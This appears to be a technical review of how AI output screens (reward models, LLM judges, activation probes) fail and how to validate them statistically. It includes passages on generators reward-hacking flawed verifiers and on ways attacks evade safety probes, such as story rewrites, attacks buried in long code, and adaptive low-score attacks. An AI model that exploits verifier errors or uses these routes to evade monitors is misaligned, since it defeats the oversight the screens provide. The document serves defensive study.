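Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), so an overrated candidate doesn't always win. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. If λ is 1 and three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, their chances of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%.

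*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for choosing λ or N. It requires a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then finds the strength of selection at which average true quality peaks. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the responses the rule would pick. Selecting harder raises average true quality when that correlation is positive and lowers it when the correlation is negative.

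For best-of-N, suppose that a response's true quality equals the percentile of its predictor score (as a fraction) up to the 95th percentile and is zero above that. The winner's average quality is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1), which peaks at 0.62 with four candidates and falls to 0.07 with fifty.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar case with 60,000 responses to one prompt, making the proxy misleading for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They then used reward models they had trained on a larger model's preferences. Where true quality peaked and then fell, tuning λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the screen.

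HedgeTune assumes that true quality has only one peak as selection gets stronger. This holds if true quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases. It does not hold for every bounded true reward, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does. For example, suppose that responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy score are good, those above the 99.99th are also good, and all others are bad. The response with the highest proxy score is then good 71% of the time with 25 candidates, about 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000.

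The need for true labels is a bigger obstacle, because a random sample of a few hundred responses includes very few of the top scorers that selection picks. Khalaf and colleagues had true scores for about 10 million responses in their second experiment because a model supplied them. Aouad and colleagues' limit on divergence, which depends on the amount of preference data, would avoid the need for true labels, but nobody can yet calculate it.

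Khattar and colleagues also found only modest gains from soft selection on a robot arm, and no single setting was best for every type of verifier error.

### Sending uncertain cases to a better screen

A cascade can use a screen that needs more compute only where the score from a lighter screen is inconclusive. In the Gemini cascade of Kramár and colleagues, a language model classifies only the requests whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the language model.

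A cascade that sends only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model can make fewer errors than either screen alone. Suppose a probe is confident about 900 of 1,000 requests, and it misclassifies 5 of those and 30 of the remaining 100. The language model would misclassify 12 in the first group and 8 in the second. The probe alone makes 35 errors and the language model alone makes 20, while the cascade makes 13, 5 from the probe on the first group and 8 from the language model on the second.

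Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash also gave a lower error than either screen alone, but sending more eventually made the results worse. The cost saving is much larger than any plausible uncertainty, but the reduction in error may not be real. The error bars for most settings overlap, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data, so the best setting may look slightly better than it is.

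The language model can't correct the probe's confident mistakes because it never sees those requests. Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and the selected probe missed 42%. A cascade narrows this gap only if the probe's scores for those attacks fall between the thresholds. An attacker who can make the probe give very low scores gets past the whole system, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

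A cascade can also correct one type of error. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a system for training on mathematics problems that uses a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This suits rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The system raised the trained generator's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but its developers did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted. Another checker in the survey was far more accurate than a rule-based one when tested on fixed answers, yet training against it improved the generator by only 0.8 points.

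### Where to spend new labels

Experiments by Aouad and colleagues showed slowly diminishing returns from adding more labels of the same kind. Adding more varied labels can help much more when the developer knows what is missing, as the long prompts did for the Gemini attention probe.

When nobody knows what is missing, it makes sense to label the candidates that the screen currently ranks highest. In the earlier example, one candidate in a thousand gets 20 extra points because of a glitch. A random sample of 500 candidates has a 39% chance of including one of these. But a glitched candidate ranks first in 63% of batches of a thousand, so a developer who labels only the top candidate from each of five batches has a 99% chance of finding one. This method needs fewer labels but more computation, since the screen has to score 5,000 candidates. It also won't find good candidates that the screen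 wrongly rejects.

Gupta and Joshi also tried to repair the judge whose acceptance of empty answers had made training collapse. They searched for short pieces of text that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them. This cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses that the original judge's false accepts had caused across two sets of problems. But a new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Labeling took almost no work here because an output without an answer is obviously wrong, but convincing wrong answers would need expert checking in every round.

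Which items get labeled can matter more than how many. In one study in the survey, a generator trained on problems without an answer key by treating its own most common answer as correct. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random. In another study, researchers sampled 16 programs per task to predict which unit tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false accepts. Repairs can also introduce new errors. In a third study, language models wrote the extra tests, and 62% of those tests wrongly rejected a correct program.

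Once a generator has begun to exploit an error, limiting the damage can take many true labels. In an experiment with planted errors, researchers periodically replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, so half of the training needed true labels. Even then, the generator kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded.

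### The repairs compared

| Repair | Errors it can reduce | Evidence | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging reward models | Errors that differ between models | Win rate up from 85.3% to 90% with separate pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Shared habits, such as overrating length; a single extreme score |
| Worst-case or variance-penalised scoring | Overrating by some of the models | No overoptimisation in best-of-N selection, even with 25% wrong labels (Coste and colleagues) | Overrating by all of the models; can reject good outputs |
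| Majority of LLM judges | Verdicts that vary between judges or calls | Up to 4.8 points gained on GPQA, almost no change on MATH-500 (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*) | Wrong answers that fool most judges |
| Penalty on concentrated selection | Large errors on rare outputs | No fall in accuracy on GSM8K as N grows (Huang and colleagues) | Errors too large for the chosen penalty |
| Soft best-of-N with HedgeTune | Overrating at the top of the ranking | About 10% higher true reward in an artificial test (Khalaf and colleagues) | Too few true labels near the top; more than one peak |
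| Cascade | Errors on cases where the cheap screen is unsure | Lower error than the language model alone, with overlapping error bars (Kramár and colleagues) | Confident mistakes by the cheap screen |
| More varied training data | Known kinds of distribution shift | Missed long attacks down from 88% to 1.3% (Kramár and colleagues) | Shifts that nobody anticipated |
| Retraining on false accepts | Exploitable errors that somebody has found | False accepts in training down from 655 to 42 (Gupta and Joshi) | The next error that a search finds |

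## How can a screen be validated before and during use?

Most developers test a screen with a random split. They shuffle their labelled examples, train the screen on some and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this until every example has been in the test set once. Both methods measure accuracy on new examples from the same sources as the training data, and a screen usually does worse on candidates from other sources.

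Choosing among screens by their results on the same test set also makes the chosen screen look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 screens on the same 1,000 bad candidates, and each screen has a true false accept rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the best one will appear to accept only about 3.7%. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to screens instead of candidates. Testing the chosen screen once on fresh examples removes the bias.

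### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random splits overstate the accuracy of classifiers for malicious prompts. The study used 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads. The harmless prompts included general questions and business emails. The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

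In cross-validation, the probe for Llama had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, and tested the probe on each one after training it on the other 16. The AUC fell by 8.4 points to 0.912, so a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4% in cross-validation. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two smaller Qwen models.

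Part of the drop may come from the way Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy within single datasets fell too. Six of them came with official test sets, which allow a comparison, although the two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset:

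| Dataset | Official test examples | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |

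In the Enron row, the probe flagged 17.4% of ordinary business emails when it had trained on none, and 0.8% when it had trained on some.

Results on one left-out dataset poorly predicted results on another. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, whose attacks are instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

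The gap exists partly because a probe can often predict a prompt's label from its dataset alone. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same Llama activations 89% of the time. But the gap was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, where the dataset doesn't determine the label.

Fomin also looked for shortcuts inside the classifier by training a second classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can interpret. Fomin took the 50 features with the largest weights and retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset cut its weight by at least half. Fomin found 14 shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma, but the count depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it ranged from 14% to 56% of the features.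 Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have passed a simple check. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information.

None of the seven standard fixes that Fomin tried closed the gap, though Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings. Most reweighted the training data or trained the classifier to ignore the source, and their effects on average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset probably also help to detect malice.

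Leaving out one dataset at a time can still overestimate a screen's accuracy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. A developer therefore has to decide how unfamiliar future candidates are likely to be, and leave out whole attack types, time periods or generators to match. None of these tests measures how well the screen resists an attacker who adapts to it.

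### How many labels does an audit need?

Suppose an auditor checks n random bad candidates and finds that the screen stopped them all. If the screen's false accept rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−fn). This falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit on f is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 labels, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one bad candidate gets through, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs roughly 474,000 labels to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

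All of these labels have to be on bad candidates. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is bad, a random sample would need 3 billion candidates to contain 300,000 bad ones. Auditors therefore write bad candidates themselves or have a language model generate them, so the 3/n limit applies only to candidates made that way. Near-copies count for less. If a model writes 1,000 variants of each of 300 attacks, and the screen treats all variants of an attack alike, the 300,000 examples provide no more evidence than 300 would.

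An audit of live traffic has to cover both the candidates that the screen stopped and those that it passed. In the earlier example of 10 million candidates, the screen stopped 50,945, of which 950 were bad, and passed another 50 bad ones. An auditor who checks only the stopped candidates can estimate the 950 but not the 50, and needs both to calculate the false accept rate of 5%. Similarly, a laboratory that runs only the 20 experiments with the best forecasts would have to run a few randomly chosen rejected ones to learn what it is missing.

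Stratified sampling makes the search for missed candidates more efficient. The auditor divides the passed candidates into groups by score and labels a random sample from each group. Multiplying the share of bad candidates in each sample by the size of the group gives an estimate of how many that group contains. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed candidates are in the most suspicious 1% of the passed pile. Labelling 10,000 candidates from that group would find about four of them, whereas labelling 10,000 from across the whole pile would usually find none.

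If the auditor labels 10,000 of the 9.85 million candidates in the other 99% and finds none that are bad, the upper limit of 3/n on the error rate still allows for about 3,000 bad candidates. Sampling by score works well for finding the screen's borderline mistakes, but it can't rule out confident mistakes, which are the most useful to an attacker.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

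Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct an estimate based on a model's predictions for a much larger pool. Suppose an LLM judge approves 70% of a million answers. People then label 1,000 random answers from the pool and find that 60% are correct. The judge approved 68% of the same 1,000, which is 8 points too high, so the estimated share of correct answers in the pool is 70% minus 8 points, or 62%.

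*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a number λ sets how much weight the predictions get:

estimate = λ × (average prediction in the large pool) + average of (true label − λ × prediction) in the labelled sample.

The example uses λ = 1, and setting λ = 0 would remove the predictions from the estimate. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, because the second term subtracts the bias that the first term adds. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes how to choose λ from the data so that a judge that predicts poorly gets little weight.

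The gain depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of the 1,000 answers in the example, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the labels alone. The 1,000 labels are then as informative as about 2,600 labels without the judge.

Confidence intervals computed without the correction, with predictions treated as true labels, missed the true value in every application tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that people who plan a study on the same assumption also collect too few labels.

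Prediction-powered inference does little to help estimate the rate of very rare errors. If the judge missed no bad candidates among 1,000 labelled ones, the auditor still can't tell whether it misses 1 in 10,000 or none.

### Labels for the candidates that selection picks

Labels on randomly chosen candidates provide little information about the winners of best-of-N selection, because few of those candidates score as high as the winners. Let u be a candidate's rank, meaning the share of all candidates that score below it. As shown earlier, the winner of a batch of N has rank u with probability density N × u^(N−1). A developer can therefore estimate the winners' average quality from the random labels by weighting each label by N × u^(N−1).

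With N = 1,000, a candidate at the 99.9th percentile gets a weight of 368, while one at the median gets practically none. A few labels decide the result, and the effective number of labels is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights average 1 and their squares average N²/(2N − 1), so n labels are worth

n × (2N − 1)/N², or about 2n/N.

For 10,000 random labels, this gives:

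| Batch size N | Effective labels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2 |

Even if 20 effective labels were all good, about 14% of the winners could still be bad.

Labelling actual winners avoids this loss. A developer who runs 300 batches of 1,000 candidates and finds all 300 winners good can conclude that fewer than 1% of winners are bad. Reaching the same precision would take about 150,000 labels on randomly chosen candidates. But the developer has to generate and score 300,000 candidates, which makes sense only when labels cost much more than computation.

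A pooled AUC can also overstate how well a screen chooses among outputs for the same task. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the verifier's AUC on software bug fixes was 0.79 across all bugs but 0.75 among fixes for the same bug. The verifier gave higher scores to fixes for easy bugs, which helps when comparing fixes for different bugs but not when choosing among fixes for the same bug.

The same paper tests how well a small labelled pilot predicts the results of drawing many more candidates. With a simulated accept/reject verifier, forecasts from 32 samples per problem extended to 8,192 samples and were off by an average of 1.9 points. With a real verifier and top-score selection, which depends on the rare highest scores, the average error was 3.3 points, even though the forecasts extended only to 16 samples.

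### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Labels for new candidates may arrive late or not at all, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the screen's own output. The simplest estimate is the screen's average confidence. If a well-calibrated classifier is 90% confident on average, it should be right about 90% of the time.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They train a simple model on labelled examples from the original source to predict whether the classifier is right, using 12 signals such as the classifier's confidence in its first choice and how far that exceeds its confidence in the second. The model then estimates the classifier's accuracy on the old test data and on the new, unlabelled data. The filter returns "suitable" if the estimates show, beyond what chance could explain, that accuracy is lower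 on the new data by no more than a chosen margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

In almost 29,000 experiments on satellite images from new years and regions, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. These experiments were far from independent, though, because they reused 46 groups of images and three trained classifiers.

The estimate is valid only if a given confidence score implies the same chance of being correct on the new data as on the old. Pouget and colleagues say the filter has no guaranteed error rate if this condition fails, and they suggest labelling a small sample of the new data to check it. For example, a probe that averages over tokens gives an attack buried in long code almost the same score as harmless code, so a method that relies on the score would treat the miss as a confident, correct decision.

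Comparing two screens gives a minimum for their combined error rate but not a maximum. If they disagree on 10% of candidates, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. The total could be higher because both screens can make the same mistake, as LLM judges often do.

No method of this kind can work for every possible shift. Suppose an operator rewrites the rules to allow a tenth of the requests that used to count as harmful. The requests, the screen and its scores stay the same, so any estimate calculated only from these also stays the same. The true error rate has changed, so the estimate must be wrong under at least one set of rules. A method can avoid this only by assuming something about how the labels relate to the candidates, and checking that assumption requires labels.

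Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare harms. The screen in the example of 10 million candidates is right 99.5% of the time. If it let everything through, its accuracy would rise to 99.99%, so a test for falling accuracy would miss the complete loss of protection. Pouget and colleagues say that their method doesn't address safety-critical uses where single errors matter, and that it assumes nobody is trying to fool it.

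### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 requests may produce no harmful answer even though a million requests would produce several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. A standard test draws one answer per request and records whether it is harmful. The researchers instead estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, which can be above zero even for requests that the model almost always refuses. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests.

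The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to a transformed version of the probabilities. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred has a probability of 10^−4 and the riskiest in a typical thousand has 10^−3, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If the exponent keeps shrinking at that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

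Jones and colleagues tested this with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all settings the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. In a smaller test that counted any answer with a key term, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

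These forecasts cover only an increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same distribution, and they did not study users who adapt. They never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead.

Estimating a tiny probability can take thousands of answers per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 originally and 1 in 2 after the change, it gets a weight of 0.0002. If it appears in 250 of 500 samples, the estimated probability is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. In their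 tests, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original model.

Checking only one answer per request greatly understated the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For another model, Phi-4, innocent rewording of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19% in the riskiest of 25 paraphrases.

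Angell and colleagues report that their estimates can predict the worst risk among unseen requests, but their test was lenient. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so almost every original request had paraphrases in both halves. Random splits of prompt datasets have the same problem, and holding out whole requests would have been a stricter test. An LLM judge also decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100,000, an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 might come entirely from the judge's errors.

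Both papers study models without a separate screen. An operator could apply their methods to a screened system by counting only the harmful answers that the screen lets through.

### A sequence of checks

The order of the tests matters, because each one can change the screen and so make earlier results out of date. A reasonable sequence is:

1. Write down what counts as bad, and have two people independently label the same few hundred candidates. If labellers wrongly mark 1 in 100 good candidates as bad, no audit that relies on their labels can confirm a much lower error rate.
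2. Train the screen with whole sources, attack types or generators left out, and look at the worst result as well as the average.
3. Choose the design and the threshold, then test the result once on labelled examples that played no part in the choice.
4. Run the complete system at the batch size planned for use, and label the winners.
5. Pay people to attack the complete system, since some faults are outside the screen.
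6. Let the screen score live candidates without acting on them, and label a stratified sample of those it would have stopped and those it would have passed.
7. Start using the screen, and keep labelling a random sample from both piles.

Some later events make these results unreliable and call for a new audit:

| Event | What may have changed | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained generator | False accept rate and the right threshold | Label the new generator's candidates |
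| A retrained screen | All error rates | Repeat the sequence, including attacks that beat earlier versions |
| New rules on what is allowed | The labels | Relabel the old test sets |
| Larger batches or a shorter shortlist | Quality of the selected candidates | Label winners at the new setting |
| New users, languages or formats | Error rates and the base rate | Label a sample from the new group |
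| A successful attack | The false accept rate for similar attacks | Test variants and search past traffic |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows how tests that use an outdated generator can mislead. The researchers tried to forecast how many of 500 software bugs would be fixed by at least one AI system in a group. When they calibrated their forecasts on a few of the oldest systems out of 175, every method predicted far too few fixed bugs, because the later systems were much stronger.

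An operator can't rely on noticing such events, because a screen can fail without any visible change in its output. If the screen in the earlier example checks 100,000 candidates a day, it stops about 509, and chance alone moves this number up or down by about 23. If the screen stopped catching bad candidates altogether, the count would fall by only 9 or 10. Adding known bad candidates to the traffic reveals such a failure much faster. With 100 of them a week and a normal miss rate of 5%, 12 or more misses in a week would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But these candidates test only for attacks that the operator already knows about, so the random audits have to continue.

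## What do statistical guarantees cover?

Some methods use labelled examples to set a proven limit on a screen's errors, whatever model the screen uses. Most of these limits apply only on average over many candidates, and only if the new candidates come from the same source as the labelled ones. Several methods relax the same-source condition, but they need other information, such as how the candidates have changed.

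### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction so that the range contains the true value at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train the predictor on one set of labelled examples.
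2. Apply it to a second set of n labelled examples, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply 1 − α by n + 1 and round up. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in that position.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the range.

Suppose a model predicts the quality of answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and its errors on 19 calibration answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 31. For 90% coverage, the developer takes the 18th smallest error, since 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. That error is 15, so a new answer with a predicted quality of 70 gets a range of 55 to 85.

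The proof requires the 19 calibration answers and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new answer's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so it has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being among the smallest 18. Random samples from one pool are exchangeable. If the new answer comes from a newer generator, its error may tend to be larger than the others, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. In large-scale screening, exchangeability is usually the first assumption to fail, because developers replace generators more often than they collect labels.

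High coverage also takes many labels. With fewer than 9,999 calibration answers, the range for 99.99% coverage is infinitely wide.

The coverage is an average over candidates. If 90% of prompts are short and 10% are long, a method can reach 90% coverage by being right about every short prompt and wrong about every long one. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can promise 90% coverage for each individual candidate, whatever the data, without making the ranges infinitely long on average. (The proofs concern inputs that vary continuously.)

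### Why coverage fails on a shortlist

A predictor can meet its coverage guarantee over all candidates and still have a very high error rate among the few that a screen selects. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with molecules screened for activity against HIV, only 3% of which are active. The conformal predictor either classified a molecule as active or left it undecided. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the molecules it classified as active were inactive. At 99% coverage, the figure was still more than 35%.

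The base rate explains this. Of 1,000 molecules, 30 are active, and 90% coverage allows 100 errors. The predictor can err only by calling an inactive molecule active, so all 100 errors end up on the shortlist. If it finds 25 of the 30 active molecules, the shortlist has 125 entries and 80% of them are wrong.

Jin and Candès propose conformal selection, which limits the expected share of false accepts on the shortlist itself. In its simplest form, each new candidate gets a p-value,

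p = (1 + number of bad calibration candidates with a higher score) / (n + 1).

The developer chooses a target q for the share of false accepts, then builds the shortlist with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. With m new candidates, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k lowest p-values are all at most qk/m, and shortlists those k candidates.

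Suppose there are 999 calibration candidates, 1,000 new ones and a target of 10%. A shortlist of 50 requires p-values of at most 0.005, so each candidate on it can have at most four bad calibration candidates scoring above it. Based on the calibration set, we would then expect about five of the 1,000 new candidates to be bad and score that high, which is 10% of the shortlist.

On the HIV data, the share of false accepts almost exactly matched the target. The method also found many more active molecules than a Bonferroni correction, which is designed to avoid even a single false accept.

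The guarantee is still an average, now over repeated shortlists. A method whose shortlist is empty nine times out of ten and entirely bad the tenth time meets a 10% target. It also takes a great many labels to pick a few candidates from a large pool. Since no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), a shortlist of 20 from 10 million candidates at a 10% target requires about 5 million calibration labels. (Jin and Candès also describe a version with random tie-breaking, which can give lower p-values by chance.)

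An operator can satisfy the exchangeability assumption by labelling a random sample of the batch being screened. Labelled outputs from an older generator may violate it. If the new generator's bad candidates score higher than the old one's did, as happened with most of the reward models in the Llama comparison described earlier, too few of the old bad candidates will outrank the new ones, and the new ones' p-values will be too low.

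Jin and Candès point out that the method can also limit errors among the candidates that a screen filters out, by reversing the labels. A safety team could use this to limit the share of harmful requests among those that pass. But if only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a screen that passes everything meets a 1% target. A useful target would be something like 1 in 100,000, which requires at least 100,000 labels.

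### Several conditions and unequal costs

Separate guarantees for correctness and harmlessness do not ensure that the answers passing both screens are mostly correct and harmless. Suppose one shortlist of 100 answers contains 10 incorrect ones, and another shortlist of 100 contains 10 harmful ones. If only 20 answers are on both lists, all 20 could be incorrect or harmful. In *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection*, Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025) extend conformal selection to candidates that must meet several conditions at once, and name the alignment of language models as a possible use.

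Some errors also do more harm than others. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) replaces the count of false accepts with any bounded measure of harm, such as how far a machine-written radiology report departs from an expert's. Users can limit either the total harm or the average harm per accepted candidate. If harm is measured from 0 to 1, limiting the total to 0.01 per candidate screened allows 10 units of expected harm in a batch of 1,000. A screen could reach that limit by accepting only 10 candidates, each with a harm of 1. Limiting the average harm per accepted candidate rules this out. Bai and Jin applied their method to language models, drug discovery and predictions about patients' health.

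### Answers from language models

Much of the conformal work on language models has the same weakness as the HIV example. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reviews methods that build sets of possible answers, so that a chosen share of the sets contain an acceptable one. These methods generally don't limit the error rate among the answers the system accepts.

A method called COIN computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a threshold accepts 600 calibration answers, of which 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.2%, so this threshold would meet a target of 5% but not 3%.

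Limiting the error rate among accepted answers is harder than limiting the number of wrong answers accepted. A stricter threshold never accepts more wrong answers, but wrong answers can make up a larger share of those it accepts. In the earlier example with three score bands, 74% of the candidates in the high band were correct, but only 40% of those in the top band were. Conformal risk control, a general method for limiting average losses, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* adapts the method to accepted answers, but the standard proof for small samples does not directly apply.

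### A calibrated classifier with the wrong shortlist

In *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) seek the smallest shortlist that contains, on average, at least k good candidates. Perfect calibration isn't enough for this, because a calibrated classifier can give the same score to candidates with very different chances of being good.

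Suppose candidates of type A are always good, candidates of type B are good 5% of the time, and the two types are equally common. A classifier that gives both types a score of 52.5% is perfectly calibrated. A developer who uses these scores to get five good candidates from a pool of 100 will shortlist nine or ten. If the whole pool is type A, five would have been enough. If it is all type B, the shortlist will contain only 0.5 good candidates on average, and the developer would have had to keep all 100 to expect five. The scores are identical in both pools, so no rule based on them can choose the right shortlist length for both.

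The researchers therefore aim for enough good candidates on average over many pools. Their method, calibrated subset selection, uses the highest threshold at which the share of calibration candidates that are both good and above the threshold is at least

k/m + √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where m is the size of the pool. The second term is a safety margin for chance in the calibration set. With five good candidates wanted from 100, 10,000 calibration candidates and an α of 10%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the threshold has to keep 6.2% instead of 5%.

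With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration set, shortlists will then contain at least k good candidates on average. An individual shortlist can still contain fewer than k. If shortlists from pools of 100 contain exactly five good candidates on average, about 12% of the shortlists will contain fewer than three.

The researchers tested the method on US Census records, with employed people as the good candidates. It shortlisted enough of them even when the researchers replaced some of the classifier's scores with noise, because it made the shortlists longer. Three methods without such a guarantee, including two standard ways of recalibrating the scores, shortlisted too few. As the classifier became less accurate for a minority group, a single threshold for everyone put fewer people from that group on the shortlist. Calibrating each group separately fixed this. A developer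 could also calibrate separately for subjects or languages in which a screen is less accurate.

The researchers assume that the data don't change and that candidates don't adapt to the screen. A changed generator violates the first assumption, and a generator trained against the screen violates both. Even when both assumptions hold, the safety margin makes the method unsuitable for picking a few candidates from a very large pool. In a pool of 10 million, a margin of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to about 122,000 good candidates, while the developer might want only 20.

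### A known change in the inputs

Weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues, allows the mix of inputs to change as long as the relationship between input and label stays the same. It weights each calibration item by its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. The developer then sorts the errors as before, but chooses the cutoff by total weight instead of by number of items.

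Suppose 90% of calibration prompts are short, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 5 points, and 10% are long, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 50. The margin for 90% coverage is about 5 points. If half of the new prompts are long, this margin covers about 54% of all new prompts. Weighted conformal prediction gives each long calibration prompt a weight of 5 and each short one a weight of 5/9. The margin rises to about 40 points, which restores 90% coverage.

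Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of new cases from the same distribution, but only 82.2% after they changed the mix of cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

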